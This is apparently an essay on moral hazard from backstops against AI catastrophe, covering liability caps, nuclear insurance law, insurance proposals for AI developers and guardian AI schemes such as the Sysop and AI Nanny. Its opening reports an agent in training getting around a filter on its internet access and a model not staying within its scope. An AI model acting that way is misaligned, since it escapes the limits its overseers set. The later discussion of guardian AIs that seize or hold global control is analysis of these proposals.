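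OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around a filter meant to limit its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, the company paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its given scope in internal tests.

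These decisions delayed products in a very competitive market, so developers do hold back to some extent. However, the pauses mostly followed accidents, and those with a known length lasted only weeks. On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the most dangerous level on its own scale for hacking ability. It began to release the model two days later, restricting the strongest hacking abilities to a small group. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The two-firm example predicts this of a company that would like to be careful and has a close rival.

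How much a backstop enforcer would loosen this restraint depends on what the companies feared. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of a catastrophe, so an enforcer with a high trigger would not have acted. OpenAI would still have faced angry customers and the Senate investigation that followed. An enforcer would be more likely to weaken the caution that comes from fear of the worst outcomes. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, after saying that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. If its managers had been sure that an enforcer would stop any catastrophic attack, they would have had less reason to wait.

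### Harm too large to pay for

Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. A company worth $50 billion loses everything in a disaster that costs $50 billion, and loses no more in one that costs $1 trillion. It therefore has no more financial reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one, even without a liability limit or government backstop.

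Suppose this company starts with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster each year. Each unit of care costs $100 million and removes 63 percent of the remaining chance, as in the virus laboratory. The company stops buying care when the chance falls to 1 in 500. If it had to pay the full $1 trillion, it would keep buying care until the chance fell to 1 in 10,000.

An enforcer also cannot fine a judgment-proof company more than the company is worth. If the enforcer stopped nine disasters in ten and confiscated the company after every attempt, the company would lose $50 billion per attempt whether or not the enforcer succeeded. It would therefore allow the same 1 in 500 chance of an attempt as it would without an enforcer, and the chance of a disaster would be 1 in 5,000. That is a tenth of the risk without an enforcer, but twice the risk if the company had cared about the full loss.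 No fine could close the gap, though a threat to the managers' own careers or liberty might.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tested whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, his estimate of about the most that commercial insurers would cover. He thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could and that several start-ups probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have had to raise the money from investors. Their finances have improved greatly since. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, and Reuters reported in September 2026, citing Bloomberg, that it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But such a valuation rests mostly on profits that investors hope for, and a catastrophe could destroy those hopes just when the company had to pay.

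Trout concluded that the race for customers, founders' overconfidence and the reputation that AI companies share were bigger problems for the industry than a lack of assets. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, public anger and stricter regulation hurt every American nuclear operator. A similar AI accident would probably hurt every developer, so the one that caused it would bear only part of the damage to the industry. However, his $20 billion test measures what insurers can cover, not how bad a disaster could be. A company that passed it easily could still be unable to pay the damages from an engineered pandemic.

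### The Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear operators have worked under a liability limit since 1957. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and private insurers would not cover a large accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The act originally combined $60 million of private insurance with a government promise of up to $500 million more.

The Act now works in three layers. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts this second layer at about $13 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's latest inflation adjustment, in 2023, raised the maximum contribution to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion from some 95 reactors. The third layer is the government's and has no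 fixed amount. The operators' liability ends where the second layer does, and the Act commits Congress to do whatever it then decides is necessary to compensate the public. For comparison, Japan's government in 2016 put the cost of the Fukushima accident, including dismantling the reactors, at about $190 billion.

Opponents of the cap on nuclear operators' liability argue that it makes operators careless. In 1977 a federal judge struck it down, finding that it tended to encourage irresponsibility about safety. The Supreme Court reversed him the following year in a case involving Duke Power. It reasoned that the cap did not weaken the government's licensing of reactors, and that in an accident the utility itself might suffer the largest losses. The Three Mile Island accident soon supported the second point, although the prospect of such losses had not prevented it. Nobody died, but the owner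 lost a reactor that had been running commercially for about three months, and the clean-up cost around $1 billion.

Economists' estimates of how much the liability cap is worth to a nuclear operator vary widely because nobody knows how likely a very costly accident is. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the value at about $22 million a year per reactor in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked their calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. If the lower figures are right, the cap can have little effect on how careful operators are. Whichever figure is right, the cap leaves some of the cost of a very large accident with the public.

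The shared layer does little to punish the operator responsible, which owes the same $166 million per reactor as everyone else. It should give operators a reason to watch one another, but Trout points out that they formed an effective body to do so only after Three Mile Island, not when Congress introduced the shared layer in 1975. The industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and relies heavily on peer pressure. It also set up a mutual insurer, owned by the operators, that insures only members of the institute and uses its inspections when setting premiums. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so each would owe a much larger share of any shared layer than a nuclear operator does and would have more reason to watch its rivals.

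The private insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was closer.

### Charging for the risk in advance

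An insurer can avoid the judgment-proof problem by collecting money before the disaster. The company worth $50 billion cannot pay $1 trillion, but it can pay a yearly fee equal to its chance of causing the disaster multiplied by $1 trillion. The fee would be $10 billion if the company took no care and $100 million if it reduced the chance to 1 in 10,000. The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming that the company's only loss in a disaster is what it pays to victims.

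| Arrangement | Yearly spending on care | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays victims until its $50 billion runs out | $161 million | 1 in 500 |
| Law caps its liability at $20 billion | $69 million | 1 in 200 |
| Government pays everything for a flat fee | none | 1 in 100 |
| Government pays everything for a fee equal to the expected harm | $461 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The cap would not affect a company worth less than $20 billion, because its assets already limit what it can lose. A cap weakens the restraint on the richest companies, which are also the most likely to build the most dangerous systems.

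*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers, meaning that it would pay for the disasters they cause, and require developers of models above a certain size to take part. For each training run, developers would pay the government a fee like the one in the last row. The government would estimate how much harm various disasters would do and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely they were.

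Developers would want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and experts earn more for answers that prove more common than predicted. An expert who thinks most others are honest can expect to earn the most by answering honestly. Most respondents would be independent, and the survey could exclude a developer's own estimate when calculating that developer's fee. The government would spend the fees partly on safety research, adding the most to projects that many developers had also chosen to fund.

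The scheme charges developers whether or not anything goes wrong. This suits catastrophes, because a court could not collect much after one. But the fee may not depend on how careful a developer is. Trout criticizes the old Price-Anderson indemnity because its fee depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to be careful once they had built it. Yet he recommends basing his fee on the amount of computing used in training, and in his sample question experts estimate how likely a model of a given size is to cause a disaster. If their estimates were the same for careful and careless developers with models of the same size, the fee would discourage large models without rewarding care. To avoid this, outside experts would have to assess each developer separately, using information from inside the companies.

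Trout acknowledges that governments, too, are judgment-proof against human extinction. In that case, as Adolph's argument about insurance implies, the promise to pay would not encourage anyone to take more risks, and the fee would simply be a tax on dangerous activity.

In a 2025 paper, Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, says he thinks insurers reduce harm despite the moral hazard they create if they have a strong reason to monitor their customers and something else, such as a race or overconfidence, is already making those customers careless. He argues that a broad requirement to carry modest insurance would meet neither condition, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and wait for data on small claims, and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries they own. He prefers a narrow requirement covering only catastrophic risks from a few large developers,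 with a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, and a ban on insuring through subsidiaries.

The nuclear record partly supports Trout, but it cannot be used to separate the mutual insurer's influence from that of the regulator behind it, which can revoke an operator's licence. A single insurer may also prefer low standards. Where courts hold a company liable only if it fell short of normal industry practice, the insurer pays less when normal practice is undemanding. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

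Trout and colleagues argued in July 2026 that private insurance could not carry the largest risks alone. They proposed that insurers and AI developers bear the first layers of loss and the government the rest. They argued that the government already faces these losses because it cannot credibly refuse to help after a disaster, as with a too-big-to-fail bank. A formal promise would at least let it ask for something in return, such as security requirements, openness about risks, or premiums. They contrasted Price-Anderson with the federal programme that has backed terrorism insurance since the September 2001 attacks. They called the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cited evidence that it has caused moral hazard.

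The contrast supports charging for a government guarantee, but the type of charge matters. Price-Anderson has brought in slightly more than it has cost, which shows that the government can avoid losing money on a guarantee as long as no large accident happens. That is not evidence that the fees made anyone careful. In the table, a flat fee that covered every expected dollar of loss would still leave the company with no reason to spend money on precautions. Security requirements and inspections would matter more, because a developer that skipped them could lose its cover before anything went wrong.

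### Two meanings of "backstop"

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a government guarantee could help finance the vast computing capacity the company needed. Critics accused OpenAI of asking taxpayers to bear its financial risks. Friar withdrew the word "backstop" within hours. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other companies would replace any that failed.

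Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it got things badly wrong. He had said in an earlier interview that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He explained that he had meant a catastrophe that only a government could deal with, such as criminals using AI to disable critical infrastructure, and that he did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies.

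Altman was right to separate a financial rescue from a rescue from catastrophe. A financial rescue protects lenders and shareholders after a bad investment. If they expected one, they would lend too readily and developers would build too many data centres, much as insured banks lent too much during the farm boom. A rescue from catastrophe protects the public, and the moral hazard it creates is carelessness about dangerous systems. A government could let OpenAI go bankrupt and still stop an attack that used its models. A rescue from catastrophe is also a financial rescue only if it keeps the company alive, for example through cheap loans or contracts after an accident the company caused.

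A law can also limit liability without rescuing anyone. In April 2026 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms." These include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage of at least $1 billion. A developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published reports on its safety practices. Anthropic opposed the bill.

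The recklessness exception would preserve some deterrence, and the reports would make some kinds of care easier to see. But a developer could publish a careful plan, follow it carelessly, and owe nothing unless it was reckless. Price-Anderson requires operators to pay into a fund before it limits what they owe. Under the Illinois bill as *WIRED* described it, the victims would bear the loss, and the developer would pay neither a premium beforehand nor a charge afterwards.

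## Guardian AI proposals

Several writers would rather build an AI that prevents an AI catastrophe than have insurers and governments pay for one afterward. Such a guardian would have far more power than any lender or ally has had. The proposals differ on what would make the guardian act and how it would treat the people it stopped.

### The Sysop

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, suggested that a benevolent superintelligence would probably become an operating system for the Solar System. He called this the Sysop scenario, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. He thought a world with many independent superintelligences would not last, because even if most were good, one would eventually be an aggressor as people built more of them. He also argued that if defences were strong, nobody could stop a tyrant behind them from creating and torturing trillions of conscious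 beings.

The Sysop would act on harms much smaller than a catastrophe, including the abuse of a single conscious AI on somebody's home computer, but it would wait for the harmful act itself. In Yudkowsky's example, a man can do anything he likes with the matter he controls until he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, when he gets an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky mentions no further penalty, so the man loses only his effort. In the laboratory model, this is an enforcer that stops every attempt and imposes no penalty, which leaves the director no reason of her own to take care.

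In a footnote to his account of the Sysop, Yudkowsky addresses a problem closely related to moral hazard, though he does not discuss whether people would grow careless. If advanced technology let people copy themselves almost instantly, and the Sysop redivided the Solar System after every birth, people could reproduce themselves into poverty at one another's expense. He proposed dividing it once, among those already alive, and requiring anyone who created a new person to give that person enough to live on, so that parents would bear the consequences of their choice. He also wrote that his reason for favouring a Sysop would disappear if someone showed that it would not help, so evidence that it encouraged recklessness would presumably count against it.

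A few years later, in the blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a gentler superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more. He did not propose to program this in, because he thought the AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection rather than have its programmers' values imposed on it. Nobody can therefore know its trigger or charge in advance. People would have to guess, as investors guess how far shares must fall before the central bank steps in.

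### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) argued that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, that nobody can halt technological progress, and that nobody yet knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI safely. He wanted a guardian, an "AI Nanny", to give people time to learn how. It would perhaps exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed apes, and it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Within 200 years it would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

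The Nanny would act much earlier than the Sysop. It would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals, which include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Goertzel compares it to an intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimpanzees. He specifies no penalty for the people it stops. He answers fourteen objections, from the difficulty of surveillance to the complaint that the idea is odious, but none of them is that people might take more risks under the Nanny's protection.

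Acting early prevents some moral hazard, because nobody can be careless with a project that the Nanny never lets them start. But people could also be careless with the extra time it gives them. If they had not learned how to build a safe superintelligence after 200 years, Goertzel suggests, they could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. If they learned how after 20 years, they would still have to wait out the other 180, which he expects to be pleasant. People would lose little by missing the deadline and gain nothing by beating it, so they would have little reason to hurry. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel also considers a Nanny with no deadline, which would permanently hold back the Singularity, the upheaval that vastly superhuman AI would bring.

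### Singletons and AI police

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A guardian AI could be a singleton, as could a world government or a tyranny.

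Bostrom defines a singleton by its powers and does not specify how it must use them. A singleton could tax dangerous activity in advance, which is close to what Trout wants governments to do with AI developers. It could also ignore the danger, even a leak that killed a million people, as long as its supremacy was not threatened.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, sort guardians by intelligence. The simplest is a surveillance network that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a large system trained on existing data and built by an international project, perhaps with a digital copy of a human mind as "AI king." The third is a police force of narrow AIs, and the fourth is Goertzel's Nanny. Apart from the Nanny, these guardians are mainly meant to stop dangerous AI, so a developer of viruses might have little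 reason to rely on them or fear them.

Following Daniel Dewey, Turchin and colleagues also separate proactive guardians from reactive ones. A proactive guardian prevents anyone else from building a powerful AI, by force if necessary. A reactive guardian lets others build one and only limits the danger. It is closer to a backstop enforcer and invites more moral hazard, because a developer can go ahead with a risky system and count on the guardian to contain it. Turchin and colleagues consider how a guardian might gain power and whether building one could start a war, but not how people would behave under one.

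### If the guardian never failed

A defender of these proposals could reply that carelessness does no harm if the guardian stops every disaster. The virus laboratory's director would then spend nothing on containment, and the disasters the guardian has to stop there would rise to one every ten years, but nobody would be infected. She would be right to stop spending, because containment would no longer make anyone safer. Yudkowsky may have had something like this in mind when he wrote that a Sysop would remove such problems entirely.

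The reply is correct if the guardian is perfect, covers every harm that matters and never leaves. But nobody could be sure beforehand that it was perfect. Even a century without a failure would not rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a nearly 3 percent chance of failure each year. Goertzel admits that his Nanny would not be free of risk. He imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake, and offers no remedy.

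### Failing everywhere at once

In the original model, the enforcer let through the same share of attempts every year. A single guardian for the whole world would be more likely to fail everywhere at once, because of a design flaw or a kind of danger it did not recognise.

Suppose there are 1,000 laboratories like hers. Without a guardian, each accepts one disaster in a thousand years, so the world has about one a year. Suppose instead that a guardian stops every attempt except in one year of each century, and nobody can predict which year. An attempt then has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, which is low enough that no director spends anything on care, and the laboratories make about 100 attempts a year. All of the century's disasters, about 100, happen in a single year. The total is the same as without a guardian, but a world that could recover from one outbreak a year might not survive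 100 at once. Each director ignores this because she counts only her own loss. Unlike Farhi and Tirole's banks, which chose to take the same risks, these laboratories fail together only because they rely on the same protector.

A guardian may also face more attempts than it can stop, especially if it is a network of narrow AIs and not a superintelligence. Suppose it can stop at most 20 a year. If the laboratories made fewer than 20, it would stop them all, so the directors would relax and attempts would rise. Attempts settle at 21, because when one in 21 gets through, the expected harm to a director from each attempt is just enough to justify the care she takes. The world still has one disaster a year, and it would have the same number if the guardian could stop 40, because the laboratories would then make 41 attempts. Extra capacity doesn't reduce disasters until the guardian can handle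 about 100 attempts a year, the most that 1,000 laboratories make when they take no care.

### Harms that do not trigger the guardian

Even a perfect guardian would stop only the harms in its mandate. Suppose there are ten small leaks, each killing one worker, for every leak that could start a pandemic, and the same containment prevents both kinds. When the 1,000 directors stop buying containment, the guardian stops every pandemic, but worker deaths rise from 10 a year to 1,000. The world may still be better off, since it used to have a pandemic every year. But the added harm falls on the workers, much as it fell on civilians in wars that stayed below an outside power's threshold for intervening.

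Governments could prevent most deaths from accidents too small for the guardian to stop by making each laboratory pay for them, because a firm can usually afford to compensate ten families even if it could never pay for a pandemic. They would have to keep their ordinary safety laws in force after the guardian arrived, even though preventing catastrophe would no longer be a reason for them. The Sysop avoids this problem by acting against small harms as well, but it has to monitor home computers to do so.

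### After the guardian leaves

Goertzel's Nanny would hand over power after two hundred years, or about eight generations. By then, nobody alive would have run a laboratory without its protection, and safety precautions might survive only in old manuals.

The Royal Navy once lost its protection against scurvy, and hardly anyone noticed because voyages had become shorter. From 1795 it gave sailors lemon juice, which prevented the disease. In the 1860s it switched to limes from British colonies in the Caribbean, whose juice contained much less vitamin C. By then steamships had shortened voyages enough that sailors got fresh food before scurvy could develop, and nobody tested the lime juice on long voyages without fresh food. A naval expedition that set out for the Arctic in 1875 carried lime juice, but many of its men fell ill with scurvy.

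If the 1,000 laboratories had no containment when the guardian left, and each took ten years to build it up at a steady pace, they would have about 215 disasters in that time, compared with ten if they had maintained their containment. Goertzel's Nanny would hand over to a more intelligent AI, which might keep protecting people, but he says he has no idea what would happen after the 200 years.

The superintelligence in *What I Think, If Not Why* would vanish only when people no longer needed it, so it should check that they could cope before it left. That condition gives people who dislike it a reason to become careful, but it gives people who enjoy its protection a reason to stay helpless. A guardian with either kind of exit could use drills to preserve old skills. For example, it might release a harmless microbe in a laboratory and see whether the staff contained it without help.

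### Help that leaves people something to do

Among these writers, Yudkowsky came closest to discussing moral hazard. In the blog post *Free to Optimize* (2009), he worried that people who believe help is very reliable will feel less pressure to use their own strength, as some children do when their parents leave them a hundred million dollars. He considered a helper that pretends it will not step in but does, and remarked that this had not worked too well for the Federal Reserve chairs Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke. He thought a superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but that people would not want it to fool them.

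He also worried about help so thorough that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them. Suppose an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000, foresees that you will earn $999,750 and gives you the missing $250. Your work makes no difference to what you end up with, because the AI would have given you the full $1,000,000 if you had done nothing. If the AI instead gave you $1,000,000 whatever you did, it would give you 4,000 times as much yet control your life less, because each dollar you earned would leave you a dollar richer.

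A guardian could make the same mistake with safety. If it adjusted its help so that every laboratory ended up with the same tiny risk, however careless the director was, she would take no care because it would not lower her laboratory's risk. She would still take 2.3 units of care if the guardian instead gave every laboratory the same equipment, which stopped nine attempts in ten, because each unit would lower her laboratory's risk.

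Yudkowsky's remedy is a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to use. He points out that people do not pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it does not adapt to anyone's needs. A commenter doubted that good rules could be so simple, since they would have to cover complicated human concerns. Another participant replied that people can predict judges, whose reasoning is also complicated, because judges think in similar ways to them. People could not predict a much more intelligent guardian in this way, so its rules would have to be plainer than a judge's.

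Some people object to any guardian, arguing that their choices would no longer matter if it always rescued them. This objection is strongest against a guardian that provides for everyone, as the AI Nanny would. It is weaker against one that stops only catastrophes, because few people plan their lives around personally preventing a pandemic. Yudkowsky would not care whether he or an AI cured cancer, as long as someone did, and most people probably feel the same about preventing a nuclear war.

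### What a caring guardian could charge

Unlike Buchanan's Samaritan, who could at least imagine refusing to help, Goertzel's Nanny could hardly refuse. It would have a duty to help abolish involuntary death and a strong inhibition against doing anything most people would firmly oppose, so it could not let a virus spread to make a careless laboratory more careful.

The Nanny could, however, destroy the virus along with the laboratory's samples and years of research, so that the director would bear a real loss and no bystander would suffer. In much of life, a caring guardian could likewise let gamblers lose their money and companies go bankrupt, and step in only when their mistakes were about to kill someone else.

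The Nanny's other goals would weaken penalties. A fine or the loss of a job means little to someone who will never lack food, housing or computers. The Nanny could still take away a director's permission to do dangerous work, which might matter a great deal to her. But if the director were popular enough, a strong majority might oppose even that, and the Nanny would have to let her off.

The Nanny might do better to reward care before anything goes wrong. Unlike the laboratory's inspectors, it could see whether a technician had checked the seal twice, because it would have access to surveillance systems and building controls. Like Shavell's well-informed insurer, it could then protect the laboratory fully and still give the director a reason to be careful.

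To do this fairly, the Nanny would have to watch how people worked as well as what they made. It would also have to estimate how likely each shortcut was to end in disaster, since most shortcuts do no harm. That takes far more surveillance than spotting a finished weapon. People might accept it in a few hundred laboratories that handle deadly viruses, but if an ordinary computer could run a dangerous AI, the guardian would have to watch nearly everyone. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to remain present even among people who had chosen to live without advanced technology, and hoped they would not notice it.

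### Counting on a guardian that does not exist yet

People can start taking risks as soon as they expect protection, even if nobody has built the protector. They are worse off than the director who overestimated her enforcer, because hers stopped nine attempts in ten.

A few people have said publicly that they are relying on a future AI. A commenter on Goertzel's article wrote that he was "counting on" an AI nanny and wanted technology to grow very quickly, so that foolish people would have less time to cause chaos. In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told an energy conference that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to build an automated researcher and use it to make superintelligence safe. The company promised the team a fifth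 of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders had left.

None of these statements shows that anyone gave up a precaution because of a future guardian. The commenter is one anonymous reader. Schmidt already thought the climate goals were out of reach, so his hopes for AI may not have changed his view of them. OpenAI's plan relied on a future AI, but OpenAI also promised more safety work in the meantime.

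In 2001, Yudkowsky argued that people should work on benevolent AI before nanotechnology, because safe AI would do more to reduce the dangers of nanotechnology than the other way round. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he recalls spending several years hoping to create AI as quickly as possible before he recognised that making it safe would take separate work. He now argues that rushing would destroy the benefits people are rushing towards. His early haste came at least partly from hope for those benefits, so it is not a clear case of moral hazard.

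He had already warned against this kind of bet in his 2001 text. He described someone comparing a certain 20 percent risk of human extinction with a plan that has a 5 percent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 percent chance of a 90 percent risk. The plan may feel better because it offers a way out, but its overall risk is about 86 percent. By the same arithmetic, accepting a 90 percent risk in the hope that a guardian will arrive in time is safer than accepting the 20 percent risk only if the chance that the guardian arrives and works is above 78 percent.

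The prospect of a guardian could also make its builders' rivals more dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky in 2008 that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them. Turchin and colleagues warn that a country might launch a nuclear strike to stop another from completing an AI designed to suppress all rivals, and that even the intention to build one could attract foreign intelligence services.

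## Which mandates invite risk and which invite excess caution

Past guarantors differed in when they helped, what they charged and what they demanded beforehand. The table compares ten arrangements.

| Case | What triggers help | What the rescued party pays | How certain help is | Rules beforehand | Did risk-taking rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured banks in the American Midwest before 1920 | A bank fails | Owners lose their stake, depositors nothing | Legal promise, weak funds | Lax supervision | Yes, most where crop prices rose |
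| German savings banks until 2005 | A bank cannot pay its debts | Creditors pay nothing | Nearly certain | Ordinary supervision | Two studies disagree |
| Investors under the Federal Reserve | Falling shares threaten the economy | Nothing | Likely, never promised | Few | Prices rose, risk-taking unclear |
| Swedish municipalities, 1974–92 | Local budget trouble | Little | Common, but discretionary | No balanced-budget law | Yes |
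| American states since the 1840s | Nothing so far | The full cost of default | Congress has refused | The states' own budget rules | Apparently not |
| Asian governments under the IMF, 1997–98 | Foreign lenders pull out | Strict conditions | Likely | Few | It fell afterwards, perhaps too far |
| America's treaty allies | An outsider attacks | Part of the cost of defence | Fairly certain | Treaty conditions | Few started wars, many spent less on defence |
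| States demanding change, with an unconditional ally | Any war, whoever starts it | Their own war losses | Fairly certain | None | Probably |
| Kosovo's rebels, 1998–99 | Mass killing of civilians | Civilians suffered, the rebels gained | Doubtful, then likely | None | Probably, in the later stages |
| American nuclear operators | Costs exceed the industry's cover | Up to $166 million per reactor, and the damaged plant | Congress must respond | Licences and inspections | Probably little |

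Risk-taking usually rose where the protected party expected help, faced weak rules beforehand and could gain more from a successful gamble than it would lose from a failed one. The nuclear operators could also expect help after the worst accidents, but they needed a licence that the regulator could revoke.

Certainty of help explains less about risk-taking than one might expect. Sweden's government decided each grant separately, and NATO never promised the KLA anything, yet risk-taking probably rose in both cases. America's allies had some of the firmest promises but seldom started wars, because few of them wanted anything they could gain by war. Bearing losses did not always restrain people either, since the owners of insured Midwestern banks took more risk even though they lost their whole stake when a bank failed. The German savings banks fit the pattern worst, since they may have taken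 more risk after they lost their guarantee.

Nobody assigned these arrangements at random, and most of them differ in several ways. The laboratory model is much simpler than any of the cases, but it lets us change one part of a mandate and keep the rest the same.

### How large the charge should be

The virus laboratory's director counts only her own loss from a disaster, L, though a pandemic would cost other people far more. Let S be the whole cost of a disaster to society, including her loss, and let K be what each intervention costs society. If the enforcer stops a share r of attempts and charges her F each time, an attempt costs society (1−r)S + rK on average and costs her (1−r)L + rF. She takes the right amount of care when these are equal, which happens when

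F = K + (1−r)(S−L)/r

Suppose L is 1,000 and r is 0.9, as before, and that S is 100,000 and K is 500. The right charge is then 500 + 0.1 × 99,000/0.9, or 11,500. She buys about 7 units of care, and the enforcer lets through roughly one disaster in 100,000 years. Without an enforcer, society would want her to buy 9.2 units, which would give about the same risk. Some of the fall in care under a guarantee is therefore a sensible saving.

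Most of the charge covers the disasters that the enforcer fails to stop. The director could never pay for such a disaster afterwards, so she pays part of the cost each time the enforcer succeeds. Legal scholars have a similar rule for wrongdoers who often escape. *Deterrence and Damages* calls it the multiplier principle. Under it, a violation with a one-in-four chance of punishment should ideally carry a penalty of four times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, likewise argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In the laboratory, each attempt does other people 10,350 of harm on average. The enforcer collects nine times in ten, so the charge is 10,350 divided by 0.9, or 11,500.

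The right charge falls as the enforcer improves. It is 99,500 if the enforcer stops half of all attempts, 1,500 if it stops 99 in 100, and about 600 if it stops 999 in 1,000, which is little more than the cost of the intervention itself. Few laboratories could pay 99,500, so charges work worst when the enforcer is weak, which is when they are most needed.

A charge larger than L also gives the director a reason to hide a leak. Once one has begun, a disaster would cost her 1,000 and a rescue would cost her 11,500, so she would rather the enforcer didn't notice. The enforcer could offer a discount to anyone who calls for help. If she keeps quiet and the enforcer has its usual nine-in-ten chance of stopping the leak, she loses 10,450 on average, so she does better to call if callers pay 10,000. That discount barely affects how much care she takes beforehand. But if the enforcer would notice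 only one silent leak in ten, keeping quiet costs her 2,050 on average, and callers would have to pay less than that. A mountain rescue team seldom learns that a climber is stranded unless somebody calls, so it has a good reason to charge nothing.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil proposes something close to this charge for AI developers. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes whose victims nobody could compensate, so courts should use punitive damages to "pull forward" that liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies the idea to near misses, such as an AI system that reveals its bad aims before it can do the most damage. Ordinary damages would cover only the small harm done, though the developer had risked a much larger one.

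In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a commenter worried that companies would eliminate warning shots while barely reducing catastrophic risk. Weil agreed that this could happen and said damages should therefore depend heavily on how closely the small harm and the uninsurable risk rise and fall together. Weil also accepted that the scheme would work poorly if decision-makers expected warning shots to be rare. A backstop enforcer would reduce this problem, because each catastrophe it stopped would be a near miss, and the responsible party would still be alive to pay damages.

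### Taking care and giving up

The director decides how carefully to run her laboratory and whether to run it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) makes the same distinction between how fast people drive and whether they drive. In his basic model, people make both decisions well under strict liability, because they pay for every accident they cause. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers pay nothing, so they ignore the accidents that even careful driving causes and drive too much.

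Moral hazard mostly affects how much care a director takes, while over-restraint affects whether she keeps her laboratory open. Suppose that the laboratory is worth 100 a year to her, and that the enforcer wrongly stops even a careful laboratory one year in a hundred. If each false alarm costs her 11,500, she loses 115 a year on average, so she closes. Yet the laboratory would have cost society only about 13 a year: 7 for care, 1 for attempted disasters and 5 for needless interventions. Society loses 87 a year because the enforcer set the right charge for encouraging care but sometimes imposed it on directors who had been careful.

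Under a free enforcer, the same laboratory stays open when it should not. The director spends 2.3 on care and expects to lose another 1 from disasters, while society bears costs of about 112 a year.

A single mandate can invite both risk and excess caution if some laboratories are richer than others. Suppose a start-up working on the same viruses owns only 100, so it can lose no more than that in a disaster or an intervention. It expects to pay about 1 a year for false alarms, buys 2.3 units of care and stays open, with about a hundred times the disaster risk of a careful laboratory that faces the full charge of 11,500. That charge makes the careful laboratory close.

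The enforcer could hold an inquiry before charging anyone, but it would have to choose a standard of proof. Louis Kaplow (2011) models this choice in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*. A lower standard deters more harm but also discourages more useful activity, and the best standard in his model is very different from the usual rule that a claim need only be more likely true than false. Suppose an inquiry clears nine in ten of the laboratories that the enforcer stopped wrongly and half of those it stopped rightly. The enforcer must double the charge to 23,000 to deter as much as before, but a careful laboratory now expects to pay only 23 a year and stays open. The inquiry helps because it clears the innocent more often than the guilty. If it cleared both equally often, the higher charge would cancel the benefit.

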